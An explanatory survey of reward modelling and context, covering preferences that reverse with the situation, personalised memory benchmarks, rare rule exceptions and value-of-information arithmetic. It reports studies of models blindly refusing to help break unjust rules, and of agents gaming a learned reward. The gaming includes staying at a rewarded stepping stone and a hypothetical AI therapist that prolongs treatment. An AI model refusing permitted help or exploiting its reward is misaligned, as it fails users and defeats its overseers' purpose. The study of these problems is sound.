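A developer who stored the date of each comparison could see the switch in 2020 and discard the older comparisons. But if a rule changed last month, there may be no new comparisons yet, and the old ones will all agree with each other, so the developer would have to learn of the change from the guideline itself.

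## Preferences that reverse when the situation is stated

A reward model that isn't given the year can't score answers about rheumatic fever correctly both before and after the guideline changed. Giving it the year seems an obvious fix. Pitis and colleagues proposed a general version of this in 2024, in which the model first infers the person's situation and then judges the answers for that situation.

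Pitis and colleagues give the example of the question "Why is the sky blue?" One answer begins with light from the sun, and another asks the reader to imagine a flashlight. The first is better if the person wants a scientific explanation, and the second is better if they want one fit for a five-year-old. Raters who don't know which was wanted have to guess, and they may guess differently. Pitis and colleagues cite studies in which two raters agreed on only about 65% of comparisons.

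### Splitting the error in two

The method can go wrong at either step, and a simple bound separates the two errors. Let D(z) be the true difference in worth between two answers in context z, and let E(z) be the model's estimate of it. Let p(z) be the true probability of that context given the request, and q(z) the model's estimate. The overall difference between the answers is the average of D(z), weighted by p(z), and the model's version is the average of E(z), weighted by q(z). Then

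error in the overall difference ≤ sum over z of p(z) × |D(z) − E(z)| + sum over z of |E(z)| × |p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging the answers once the context is given. The second is the error about the context, which counts for more when a lot depends on the context. The bound follows from adding and subtracting p(z) × E(z) inside the overall error, because the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes.

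In the milk example, serving the milk beats throwing it away by 13 points if it is fresh and loses by 97 if it is spoiled. One carton in five is spoiled, so serving loses by 9 points on average. Suppose a robot thinks that serving spoiled milk loses by only 87 points and that only one carton in ten is spoiled. It calculates that serving wins by 0.9 × 13 − 0.1 × 87 = 3 points, so it serves the milk. Misjudging how bad it is to serve spoiled milk accounts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of its 12-point error, and misjudging how often milk is spoiled accounts for the other 0.1 × 13 + 0.1 × 87 = 10. Correcting the second mistake alone would stop the robot from serving the milk, but correcting the first alone would not.

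If the robot reads the date and so knows whether the milk is spoiled, the second sum is zero. The robot then only needs to know which action is better for this carton, which preference comparisons can show. It no longer matters that they don't show how much people mind spoiled milk.

The bound doesn't determine how detailed a context should be. With no context at all, the whole error falls in the first sum. With a context such as "the preferred answer is B", judging is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as answering the question. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off in between. They also suspect that a request has fewer possible contexts than possible answers. If so, developers might do better to pay people to describe the context than to pay for more comparisons.

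### Pairs of contexts with opposite answers

The proposal works only if models judge correctly once they have the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which every example has one request, two good answers and two contexts, and changing the context reverses which answer is better.

One request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second for a student entering a business competition. Each context comes in two forms. A criterion is a sentence stating what matters, such as verified nutritional facts. A scenario describes the student's situation, and the model has to infer what matters.

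Since every context has a counterpart that reverses the answer, a model that ignores the context gets about 50%. Ignoring the context may not lower scores on other tests. On an earlier dataset that also supplied a context with each comparison, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the context and 86.0% with it, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model used the context.

These were the results in 2024, on models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

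| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Small reward model (Mistral, 7B) | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same small model after training on such pairs | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

All four models used the context, but the three without special training did much worse when they had to infer what mattered from a scenario. GPT-4 Turbo's figures are probably a little low, because it gave each answer a whole-number score and the researchers broke ties at random.

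Training on pairs nearly closed the gap, but GPT-4 Turbo had written both the training pairs and the test pairs and filtered out the poor ones. The researchers judged 100 examples of each form and agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels, so the labels are good, but the examples are easier than real ones. On a test that other researchers had built, the same training raised the small model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

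Pitis and colleagues also tested an obvious criterion, telling the models that they were "seeking bad examples" and that poor answers should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would reverse its usual verdicts. On a set of people's votes between chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with the voters 72% of the time, so its agreement should have fallen to 28%, but it fell only to 39%. Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, going from 73% to 70%. The small model trained on pairs fell from 77% to 52%, when it should have reached 23%. Real users seldom ask for bad answers, but the test shows that a model can respond almost perfectly to one kind of context and only partly to another.

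Another experiment tested both steps together. The researchers described five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers for them. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a profile from some of each user's choices, and the small model used that profile to predict the user's other choices. The small model's accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. Mistakes in the profile inferred from 32 choices therefore lowered accuracy by about 4 points, but the small model was still wrong about 20% of the time with the true profile. Some of those remaining errors may be due to noise in the labels, because GPT-4 Turbo reproduced only 73.8% of its own choices when it scored the answers one at a time.

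### Preferences that an assistant remembers

Many assistants now store what they learn about a user and add it to the prompt in later conversations. This supplies much missing context, but a user's real preference may still not suit the current task.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages, for example to a tax official or a loan officer, on behalf of users who liked jokes, emojis or a nickname. Human annotators had decided which of these preferences suited each message. Each model applied between 38% and 86% of the unsuitable preferences. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate, but it also applied only half of the suitable ones. GPT-5.2 distinguished best between the two, applying 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones, while Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% and 86%. Every model could recall every preference, so forgetting doesn't explain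 the errors.

Yoon and colleagues reduced this fault fairly easily by adding an instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misuse fell from 86% to 13%, and it still applied 85% of the suitable preferences. GPT-5.2's misuse fell only to 22%. Letting models reason at length before writing made them apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

Someone who likes jokes would clearly not want one in a letter to the tax office. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a remembered preference should determine the answer to an everyday request, only inform it, or play no part. People were right 95% of the time and GPT-5 51%, even though the prompt reminded the models to consider whether the preference applied. When the preference should have played no part, people were right 86% of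 the time and GPT-5 12%.

Their remedy also infers the context first, by asking what the user would have said. If m is the memory,

P(intent | request, m) ∝ P(request | intent, m) × P(intent | m)

Suppose an assistant remembers that someone likes music with a strong rhythm, and the person asks for something to help them sleep. The last factor, how likely the person is to want their usual music in general, is high because of the memory. But someone who wanted that music would be very unlikely to ask for something to help them sleep, so the first factor on the right is tiny and the assistant should set the memory aside. Feng and colleagues found that this approach improved accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant.

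### The same request in two situations

A model can do well on separate examples by applying preferences often or rarely, whichever suits the test. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026), a test of eight models, prevented this by pairing situations, much as Pitis and colleagues had paired contexts. Each pair keeps the same remembered preference and request but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers.

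For example, a user who only thinks food is worth ordering if it is mouth-numbingly spicy asks, "What should I order?" A bird's-eye chilli hot pot is a good suggestion if the user is eating alone at a noodle place. It becomes a bad one if the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce, even though the user still loves spicy food.

The test has 1,227 such pairs, built around 45 preferences. The situations differ in things like who the recommendation is for, how much time or money is available, and how the user feels. The prompt also contains 15 other memories and an instruction to use memories when relevant. Each model handles the two situations in separate conversations, so it can't compare them.

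The test had two versions. In one, the models chose among four replies, which were the same in both situations: one follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges doing so, one departs from it without comment, and one is about something else. In the other, the models wrote their own answers. The table shows how often each model chose correctly in both situations of a pair, and how often its written answers used the preference in both.

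| Model | Both choices right | Both written answers right | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
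| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Every model chose better than chance, which would get both situations right in 12.5% of pairs. When writing, the models nearly always followed the preference whatever the situation.

One pair concerns a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. When the user's wristband had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending an Ethiopian pour-over. When the wristband had only enough credit for the self-serve urn, it chose the reply recommending the house drip coffee. Both choices were right. Its written answer for the first situation was also right, but its answer for the second began "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on a pastry, then walking 35 to 40 minutes to a shop that pours coffee by hand.

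The user had asked what to order here, but the answer kept to the coffee preference by moving the purchase somewhere else. Some users that particular about coffee might prefer this to a cup from the urn. But the wristband had only enough credit for the urn, and the answer didn't address whether that would cover a pastry.

### Why choosing went better than writing

Part of the gap between the two columns comes from the scoring, which sets more conditions for written answers than for choices, and Lu and colleagues warn against comparing the columns directly. A pair of choices is right if the model picks the reply that follows the preference in the first situation and either of the two that depart from it in the second. In a pair of written answers, the first must use the preference, the second must not rely on it even implicitly, and both must suit their situations. A written answer that suggested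 mild soup with chilli oil on the side might fail for partly following the preference, although one of the correct replies in the choosing test recommends the same thing.

The researchers also excluded pairs in which either written answer covered both possibilities, for instance by recommending one dish for someone eating alone and another for someone with company. They did this because the model had been told which situation it was in and should have decided. Together with a few invalid outputs, this removed between 74 and 216 pairs per model. The exclusions can't explain the low scores, because no model would have scored above about 29% even if every excluded pair had counted as right.

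A better comparison uses only the pairs on which a model had chosen correctly in both situations. Claude Opus 5 did so on 719 of the pairs left after the exclusions, and its written answers used the preference in both situations for 641 of those (89%). Across the eight models, this share ranged from 72% to 92%. The models also often wrote an answer that followed the preference in a situation where they had picked a reply that didn't.

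Being shown the possible replies probably helps the models. A model that is given "order the house drip coffee" doesn't have to generate that option, and it can rule out a pour-over that costs more than the wristband allows, even without any information about the user's tastes. With the memories removed, five models still picked the reply that followed the missing preference in 30% to 40% of the situations where that reply was right, but in only 2% to 3% of those where it was wrong. The choosing test therefore overstates how well models weigh a preference against a situation, because the situation alone often rules out the wrong reply.

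Lu and colleagues suggest that, when writing, a model may treat a stored preference as a requirement and reason about how to satisfy it before checking whether it applies. This hypothesis would explain the walk to the other coffee shop and why longer reasoning may not help. One way to test it would be to have a model draft one answer that follows the preference and one that doesn't, then choose between them, which would turn the writing task into a choosing task.

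Telling models that a preference can be true and still not apply gave mixed results. Scores on written pairs rose from 17.9% to 26.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.7% to 10.3% for GLM-5.3, but fell slightly for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the choosing test, the instruction reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it also reduced correct use from 76.4% to 67.6%. The benefit was much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro got from a similar instruction about formal letters. A model can probably recognise a formal letter from the recipient alone, but here it has to connect the credit on a wristband with a taste in coffee.

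The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded all the written answers and no person checked its grades. It did not simply find the preference everywhere, since its average score for preference use in the second situation fell from between 65 and 84 out of 100 to between 8 and 16 when the researchers removed the memories. Two people checked 200 of the pairs, and both confirmed the intended contrast in 180. But the researchers had revised 107 of those pairs before the check, and the models had been tested on the original versions. In 20 of the 400 situations, both people thought none of the four replies was acceptable, so even a perfect model might not get every choice right. Faults like these could explain some of the wrong choices, but hardly a success rate below 20% in writing.

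### What users think of being remembered

In all these tests, someone other than the user decided when a preference should apply. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on the person's stored memories.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
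|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Using memory more made the answers less popular. The researchers had picked questions where memory changed the answer a lot, so these figures don't describe everyday use. But those are also the questions where it matters most that the assistant uses memory well.

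AI judges and standard reward models chose the answers with memory much more often than the users did, even though they could read the memories too. A developer who relied on them would train an assistant to bring up the user's past more than the user wants. On the clearest preferences, an AI judge predicted the users' choices 59.6% of the time. A model that learned from other users' choices how to weight 12 features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted personal assumptions, did so 72.8% of the time.

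That may be close to the limit. Ten of the participants repeated some comparisons three days later. In the 46 repeated comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, they preferred the same answer again only 74% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the remaining error comes from people changing their minds.

### Reversing a user's past choices

An assistant's memory usually states a preference in words. A personalised reward model may instead get only a few of the user's past comparisons, each marked to show which answer the user chose and which they rejected, and has to infer the preference from them. If the model does infer it, swapping the marks should change its verdict, because the same comparisons then describe a user with opposite tastes.

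Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, ran this test with simulated users and four past comparisons for each prediction. They trained two small models to use the comparisons in the prompt, then swapped which answer was marked as preferred in some of those comparisons. They kept only the swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the new record would prefer the other answer in the prediction, and counted only predictions that had been right before the swap. A model that inferred preferences correctly from the record would therefore change its prediction every time, but these models did so only 14% of the time on average.

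The comparisons did have some effect. On one dataset, adding them raised a model's accuracy on its training examples from 48% to 97%. But its accuracy on new examples was only 53%, so it had learned something from them that didn't carry over. Wang and colleagues suggest that it used shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the record. An instruction to pay attention to the marks raised the rate of changed verdicts from 7% to 9% on that dataset but lowered it from 21% to 8% on another.

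These models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and they were right on 51% to 60% of new examples. Many of their correct predictions must have been lucky guesses, so there was no reason to expect those predictions to change when the record did. The result is good evidence that small models can train on such records without learning to use them, but weak evidence about large models. GPT-4 Turbo, a larger model, could infer useful profiles from a handful of choices in 2024.

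Their remedy is a very brief round of training for each user. The model turns each past answer, together with the question, into a list of numbers. Call this list k⁺ for a chosen answer and k⁻ for a rejected one. The method then adjusts a small part of the model's weights so that, in the simplified case that the researchers analyse, the score of a new answer with list k changes by

c × sum over past comparisons of (k⁺ − k⁻)·k

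where c is a positive constant. A new answer gains if it resembles what the user chose and loses if it resembles what they rejected. Swapping all the marks exchanges k⁺ and k⁻ everywhere, so the change keeps its size and reverses its direction.

Suppose the original weights favour answer A over answer B by 1 point, and the user's record adds 3 points to A's lead, so A wins by 4. Swapping all the marks makes the record subtract 3 points instead, so B wins by 2. If the original weights had favoured A by 5 points, A would have won either way, so even this method doesn't guarantee a changed verdict. In the experiments, it changed 78% of verdicts.

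The adjustment needs no lengthy optimisation, and scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with the comparisons in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to process them again for every answer. On the dataset with two types of user, accuracy rose from 53% to 75% for the smaller model, but on the one with 120 more varied users, it rose only from 51% to 61%. A model can evidently respond to a user's record without predicting the user well, although four comparisons may be too few to describe someone with complicated tastes.

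This training also makes past choices count for more, when the coffee drinker at the urn needed them to count for less. Four records of choosing hand-poured coffee over drip would raise the score of hand-poured coffee, though none shows what the user would do with too little credit. Each list of numbers depends on the question as well as the answer, so a question that mentioned the wristband might match the old choices less closely and weaken their effect. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

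## Rules with rare exceptions

People run short of money often enough for a learner to see how it changes what they order. Other circumstances overturn a preference so rarely that the learner may never see it happen.

Doctors, for example, normally have to tell patients the full truth. *Decision making and consent*, from the UK's regulator of doctors, the General Medical Council, warns that patients can come to serious harm if they don't get the information they need. But a doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. Lawyers call this therapeutic privilege. According to Carr's *The ‘therapeutic privilege exception’* (2023), US courts first formulated it, people rarely refer to it, and it succeeds as a legal defence even more rarely.

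*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) collects the conditions for withholding information from a patient from professional codes. The doctor must believe that hearing the information, as opposed to having the illness, would cause this particular patient serious harm and not just ordinary distress. The doctor must also consult a colleague, record the benefits and harms, and plan to tell the patient once they can bear it.

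In the notation of the milk example, a is telling the patient and z is whether hearing the news would seriously harm them. The right answer can differ between two patients who have the same diagnosis and ask the same question.

### One case in a thousand

Suppose this exception arises once in 1,000 comparisons. A model that always prefers full disclosure is then right 99.9% of the time. A sample of 1,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

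Choosing the most accurate model can lead to more harm. Suppose one case in 1,000 is an exception. A model that gets every ordinary case right but misses every exception is 99.9% accurate. A second model that handles every exception correctly but makes two mistakes in every 1,000 ordinary cases is about 99.8% accurate. If missing an exception does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the first model does about 250 times as much harm as the second.

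Even when the data contain exceptions, a learner may mistake them for errors. Suppose raters choose wrongly in 2% of comparisons. Out of 100,000 comparisons, 100 involve the exception, and raters correctly reject disclosure in 98 of them. They also reject it by mistake in 1,998 of the other 99,900. If the records show which patients were at risk, 98 rejections out of 100 is an obvious pattern. If they don't, the learner can't separate those 98 from the mistakes. Only about one rejection in 21 is a real exception, so a sensible learner will treat them all as errors.

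A developer with a million comparisons would have about 1,000 examples of this exception, which is plenty. But a rule may have 1,000 different exceptions, each arising once in a million cases. A million comparisons would then contain no example of about 370 of them. Developers can write examples themselves, but only of exceptions they have thought of.

Optimisation could make rare cases matter more than their frequency suggests. In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) hypothesises that the parts of a reward model that handle rare cases get too little training and become overconfident, so a system trained to maximise the score may learn to exploit them. The paper reports no experiments.

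### Can better principles absorb the exceptions?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another and be irrelevant in a third, so exceptions are not just gaps in badly written rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is usually a reason to make the remark. If the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason to make it, and is sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Dancy calls this view holism about reasons, and concludes that moral judgment doesn't depend on having a suitable set of principles.

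The usual reply is that reasons can change direction in a regular way. Suppose h is 1 if hearing a diagnosis would seriously harm the patient and 0 otherwise, and that

worth of telling the patient = 23 − 58h

A single formula then makes telling count in favour by 23 points in one case and against by 35 points in the other. The philosophers McKeever and Ridge use Kant to make this point. He arguably thought that the happiness an action brings counts in its favour only if the action is otherwise permissible. Dancy's view of reasons can therefore be right even if principles exist.

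Dancy answers that principles of this kind would be "cosmic accidents". If so, a learner would have no grounds for expecting them to hold in new cases. But whether they are accidents depends on what makes things good, and holism doesn't settle that.

Another reply is to include all the circumstances in the reason itself. The reason for making the remark would then be that it is funny, inoffensive and likely to please this audience. Critics object that such a detailed reason would seldom occur twice. This also makes learning difficult in practice, because 20 yes-or-no circumstances make over a million combinations, most of which would never appear in the data.

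In *Ethics without reasons?*, Roger Crisp objects that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons. Being funny presumably matters because people enjoy it, so it stops mattering when they don't. But Crisp finds it hard to deny that causing an animal to suffer always counts against an action. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity similarly defends a middle position, in which some considerations count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others never switch.

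If Crisp and Cullity are right, a learner could learn the considerations that stay fixed and use them to work out when a rule fails, so it might not need a complete list of exceptions. The philosophers Lance and Little describe how a rule can fail. Lying is normally wrong, but the rule against it no longer serves its purpose in a game where deception is part of the fun.

### Twelve models acting as professionals

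Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested whether language models apply exceptions that professions have written down. They used 24 documents to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security, then wrote 107 scenarios. Of these, 80 tested the normal rule and 24 tested exceptions. They excluded the other 3 from the scores because those had no agreed answer.

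In one exception, a solicitor should clearly make a filing because it is due today, the client is unconscious in hospital, and the solicitor has the authority to file. In a similar scenario, the client has only missed two calls and there is no deadline, so the solicitor should keep trying to reach them. Each of the 12 models answered every scenario ten times, and three AI judges graded the answers.

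The models chose the appropriate action 95.9% of the time. In 3.5% of the relevant responses they missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3% they invoked one that didn't. They scored 86.7% on scenarios close to the boundary of an exception.

The models gave the correct professional reason much less often, in 46.1% of responses. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best, at 76.9%, and Gemma 2 27B did worst, at 25.6%. In another 42.1% of all responses, the models appealed to a general value such as honesty. The wrong reason can matter even when the action is right. For instance, a model that withholds a diagnosis out of kindness might also withhold it from someone who would only be upset. However, a stated reason may not be what produced the answer, and the judges disagreed about what counts as a professional reason. One judge found one in only 28.9% of responses.

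A second experiment gives better grounds for doubt. The researchers changed how serious the consequences were without crossing the threshold for any exception, so the right action stayed the same. When a doctor had left something out, Llama 3.1 70B was right 100% of the time if the consequences were serious but only 8.8% if they were minor, although the duty to tell the patient was the same. In the confidentiality scenarios, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the consequences were serious, with Gemma 3 27B falling from 92.5% to 30.0%. The models seem to have become more likely to disclose as the possible harm increased, whether or not the exception's conditions were met.

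A false-alarm rate of 1.3% is also less reassuring when exceptions are rare. If the exception arises once in 1,000 cases, a model with the measured error rates will invoke it correctly about once and wrongly about 13 times in those cases. The true number of false alarms should be lower, because the researchers designed the test cases to resemble exceptions, but the risk of false alarms helps to explain why a doctor has to consult a colleague. If a second judge has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 85% of the exceptions on which both agree will be genuine. A second copy of the same model would be much less useful, since it would tend to make the same mistakes.

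No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios. The test is also weak evidence about unwritten exceptions, because the professional codes are public and the models had probably seen them in training.

### Requests to break a rule

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, got a very different result. They wrote 1,290 messages in which a user asks for help breaking a rule. In some, the rule was fair and deserved compliance. In the rest, the rule didn't deserve compliance because the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or pointless, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user's circumstances justified an exception.

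Eighteen versions of models from seven families refused 75.4% of the requests about rules that did not deserve compliance, counting as refusals answers that offered sympathy or general information but not the help requested. For justified exceptions alone, the models helped in 22.7% of cases, the worst result of the four groups. They helped with 4.2% of requests to break fair rules, so they did make some distinction.

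In 57.5% of the cases where the rule didn't deserve compliance, the models discussed why it might not, but usually declined anyway. The true figure is probably lower, because human reviewers found the AI judge too generous in deciding what counted as discussing the reason.

Here is how the two studies treated exceptions.

| | Professional scenarios | Requests to break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role | A professional making the decision | A chatbot answering a stranger |
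| Evidence for the exception | Facts stated in the scenario | The user's own account |
| May the model decline? | No, the prompt forbids it | Yes |
| Exceptions not acted on | 3.5% | 77.3% |

The two tests in the last row measure different things. A model that understood an exception perfectly could pass the first test and still fail the second if it didn't believe the user. Suppose a model gains 10 points for helping with a genuine exception, loses 100 for helping someone who has made up a story, and gets 0 for refusing. It should then help only if it is at least 91% sure the story is true. It could discuss the user's reason sympathetically, find it quite convincing, and still be right to decline.

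This can explain only part of the result. Models still refused 59.6% of the time when requests needed no independently dangerous knowledge, where a false story would presumably do less harm. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable too. The category of justified exceptions included breaches of both a rule's wording and its purpose, which are hard to justify, although an automatic filter was supposed to remove debatable cases.

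Making models more willing to help would not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about rules that didn't deserve compliance, the most of any model, while the GPT-5.4 versions helped with at most 10.8%. But Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of the requests to break fair rules. Pattison and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models refuse blindly because they treat following rules as a goal in itself rather than a means to something else.

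### Working out exceptions from purposes

If rules are means to ends, an agent that knows what a rule is for may be able to predict exceptions it has never seen. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people constantly make this kind of inference. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or seen how they behave around scorpions, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want one in the bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, which is enough to infer that preference.

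De Font-Reaulx expresses the idea as a formula. The value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + sum over x of [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

For example, if avoiding flu is worth 100 points and a vaccine cuts the risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth 6 points. It is worth nothing to someone who is already immune. An agent can work this out without ever seeing an immune person turn down a vaccine.

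The same calculation can produce the doctor's exception. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being told the truth is worth 5 points in itself, making an informed decision is worth 50, and serious harm is worth −200.

| Effect of telling the patient | Ordinary patient | Patient at serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worth in itself | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of an informed decision rises from 50% to 90% | +20 | +20 |
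| Chance of serious harm rises from 1% to 2%, or from 1% to 31% | −2 | −60 |
| Total | 23 | −35 |

The formula 23 − 58h comes from these totals. If the news would also cause distress worth −10, the ordinary patient's total would be 13 and the doctor should still tell them, which matches the condition that distress alone is not enough to justify withholding the news.

A learner can predict the exception without having seen an example of it. Doctors weigh serious harm whenever they choose a drug or an operation, so the learner can estimate how much serious harm matters to them from thousands of ordinary decisions. It then needs to know only that a particular patient is at risk.

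This is probably the most promising way to handle exceptions that are missing from the data, but the learner has to identify the purpose correctly.

Records of ordinary cases may not reveal a rule's purpose. A hospital might insist on full disclosure because it helps patients, or because it protects the hospital from lawsuits. Both purposes lead to the same behaviour with 999 patients out of 1,000, and the records omit the one case where they could differ. A learner therefore needs other evidence, such as what the hospital does when disclosure makes a lawsuit more likely.

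It also has to find all the important purposes. If it finds only that disclosure prevents harm, it will withhold far too much, and if it finds only that disclosure informs decisions, it will miss therapeutic privilege. The professional codes also let doctors respect a patient's advance request not to be told, which makes sense if protecting the patient's right to decide is one of the purposes. But nobody could deduce from these purposes exactly how serious the harm has to be to justify withholding information.

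People can supply some of this by explaining their decisions, much as reasons helped robots learn which features mattered. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) trained models on people's judgments about when to depart from a policy. When the examples included explanations as well as yes-or-no answers, 50 were enough to bring OpenAI models meaningfully closer to human judgment, and the models also improved on new kinds of scenario. Gemini models trained on 303 examples improved with or without explanations, so explanations are not always necessary.

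A purpose may also rest on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they think it hardly affects their health. The formula can reveal the mistake, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help the person get what they want now or what they would want if they knew the facts.

### Mistaking means for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a learner can go badly wrong if it misses the purpose of a choice. For example, Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes vegetables, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes them. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

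They prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. In their example, an agent starts in an ordinary situation worth 0 points per step. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes it to a stepping stone, which costs 1 point. From there it can go on to the goal, which is worth M points, and then back to the start. It can also stay on the stepping stone. If it always moves on, its average per step is

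ε × (M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With ε = 1% and M = 100, that is about 0.97 points. Suppose the learned score gives the stepping stone +5 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the agent get there. Staying put then appears to earn 5 points per step, compared with about 1.03 for moving on. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses a point every step.

Ordinary reward learning can cause this confusion. People who compare short clips of behaviour often consider what they expect to happen next, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what is in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the situations, the learned score measures how promising each situation is rather than how good it is in itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a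 learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then build up to longer periods. An AI that learned to value the short periods for their own sake might keep assigning them indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would stop coming.

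Such extreme failures are most likely when the agent can rarely reach the real goal but can easily keep returning to a step that leads there. A doctor deciding once whether to tell a patient is not in that position, and a slight confusion would probably do little harm. If the learner added 5 points to the worth of telling, the total for the at-risk patient would still be −30. But a learner that treated all 23 points as the worth of telling in itself would tell every patient.

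One possible remedy is to estimate separately what each situation is worth in itself and what people expect to follow from it. Van Roy (2025) describes a method for doing this in *Reward Learning*. But people may distinguish situations that look the same to the learner. If the doctor knows that a patient is at risk and the learner doesn't, the learner will still have trouble explaining why the doctor kept quiet.

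An agent that knows a rule's purpose can also find exceptions where there should be none. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found essentially no exception to the rule that finance professionals must not let a client or employer override their judgment. Much of the rule's value comes from other people being able to rely on it, though an accountant could easily imagine a case where giving way once would do more good than harm. A doctor's honesty is valuable partly for the same reason. If patients know that doctors withhold bad news whenever it seems best, they will have less reason to believe good news. De Font-Reaulx's formula can include that loss of trust among the effects of keeping quiet, but an agent that considers only the patient in front of it will leave it out.

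## Milk with an unread date: when to check, ask or act

A doctor who suspects that bad news would seriously harm a patient can talk to a colleague before deciding, and a robot with a carton of milk can turn it around and read the date. Both checks take some effort, so the question is when they are worthwhile.

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns a fact before acting, compared with acting at once. When one carton in five is spoiled, a robot that acts at once should throw the milk away, which is worth −3. If it reads the date first, and the date is always right, it serves the fresh milk and throws away the spoiled milk:

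0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−3) = 7.4

Reading the date is therefore worth 7.4 − (−3) = 10.4 points. If looking costs 1 point, the robot should look.

If only one carton in a hundred is spoiled, serving without looking is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. Reading the date first raises this by 0.97 to 9.87, so a check that lowers the score by 1 point is not quite worth making.

Let p be the chance that the milk is spoiled. When p is below about 12%, a robot that doesn't check the date will serve the milk. Checking changes what it does only if the milk is spoiled, in which case it scores −3 instead of −100, a gain of 97 points. The expected gain is therefore 97p, which exceeds the 1-point penalty for checking once p is above 1/97, or about 1.03%. If serving spoiled milk scored −1,000, this threshold would fall to 1/997, or about 0.1%. When p is above about 12%, the robot would otherwise throw the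 milk away, so checking helps only if the milk is fresh, and the expected gain is 13(1 − p).

| Chance of spoilage | Best action without looking | Expected utility without looking | Expected utility after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Serve | 8.9 | 9.87 | 0.97 |
| 11.8% | Either | −3 | 8.46 | 11.46 |
| 20% | Throw away | −3 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 50% | Throw away | −3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
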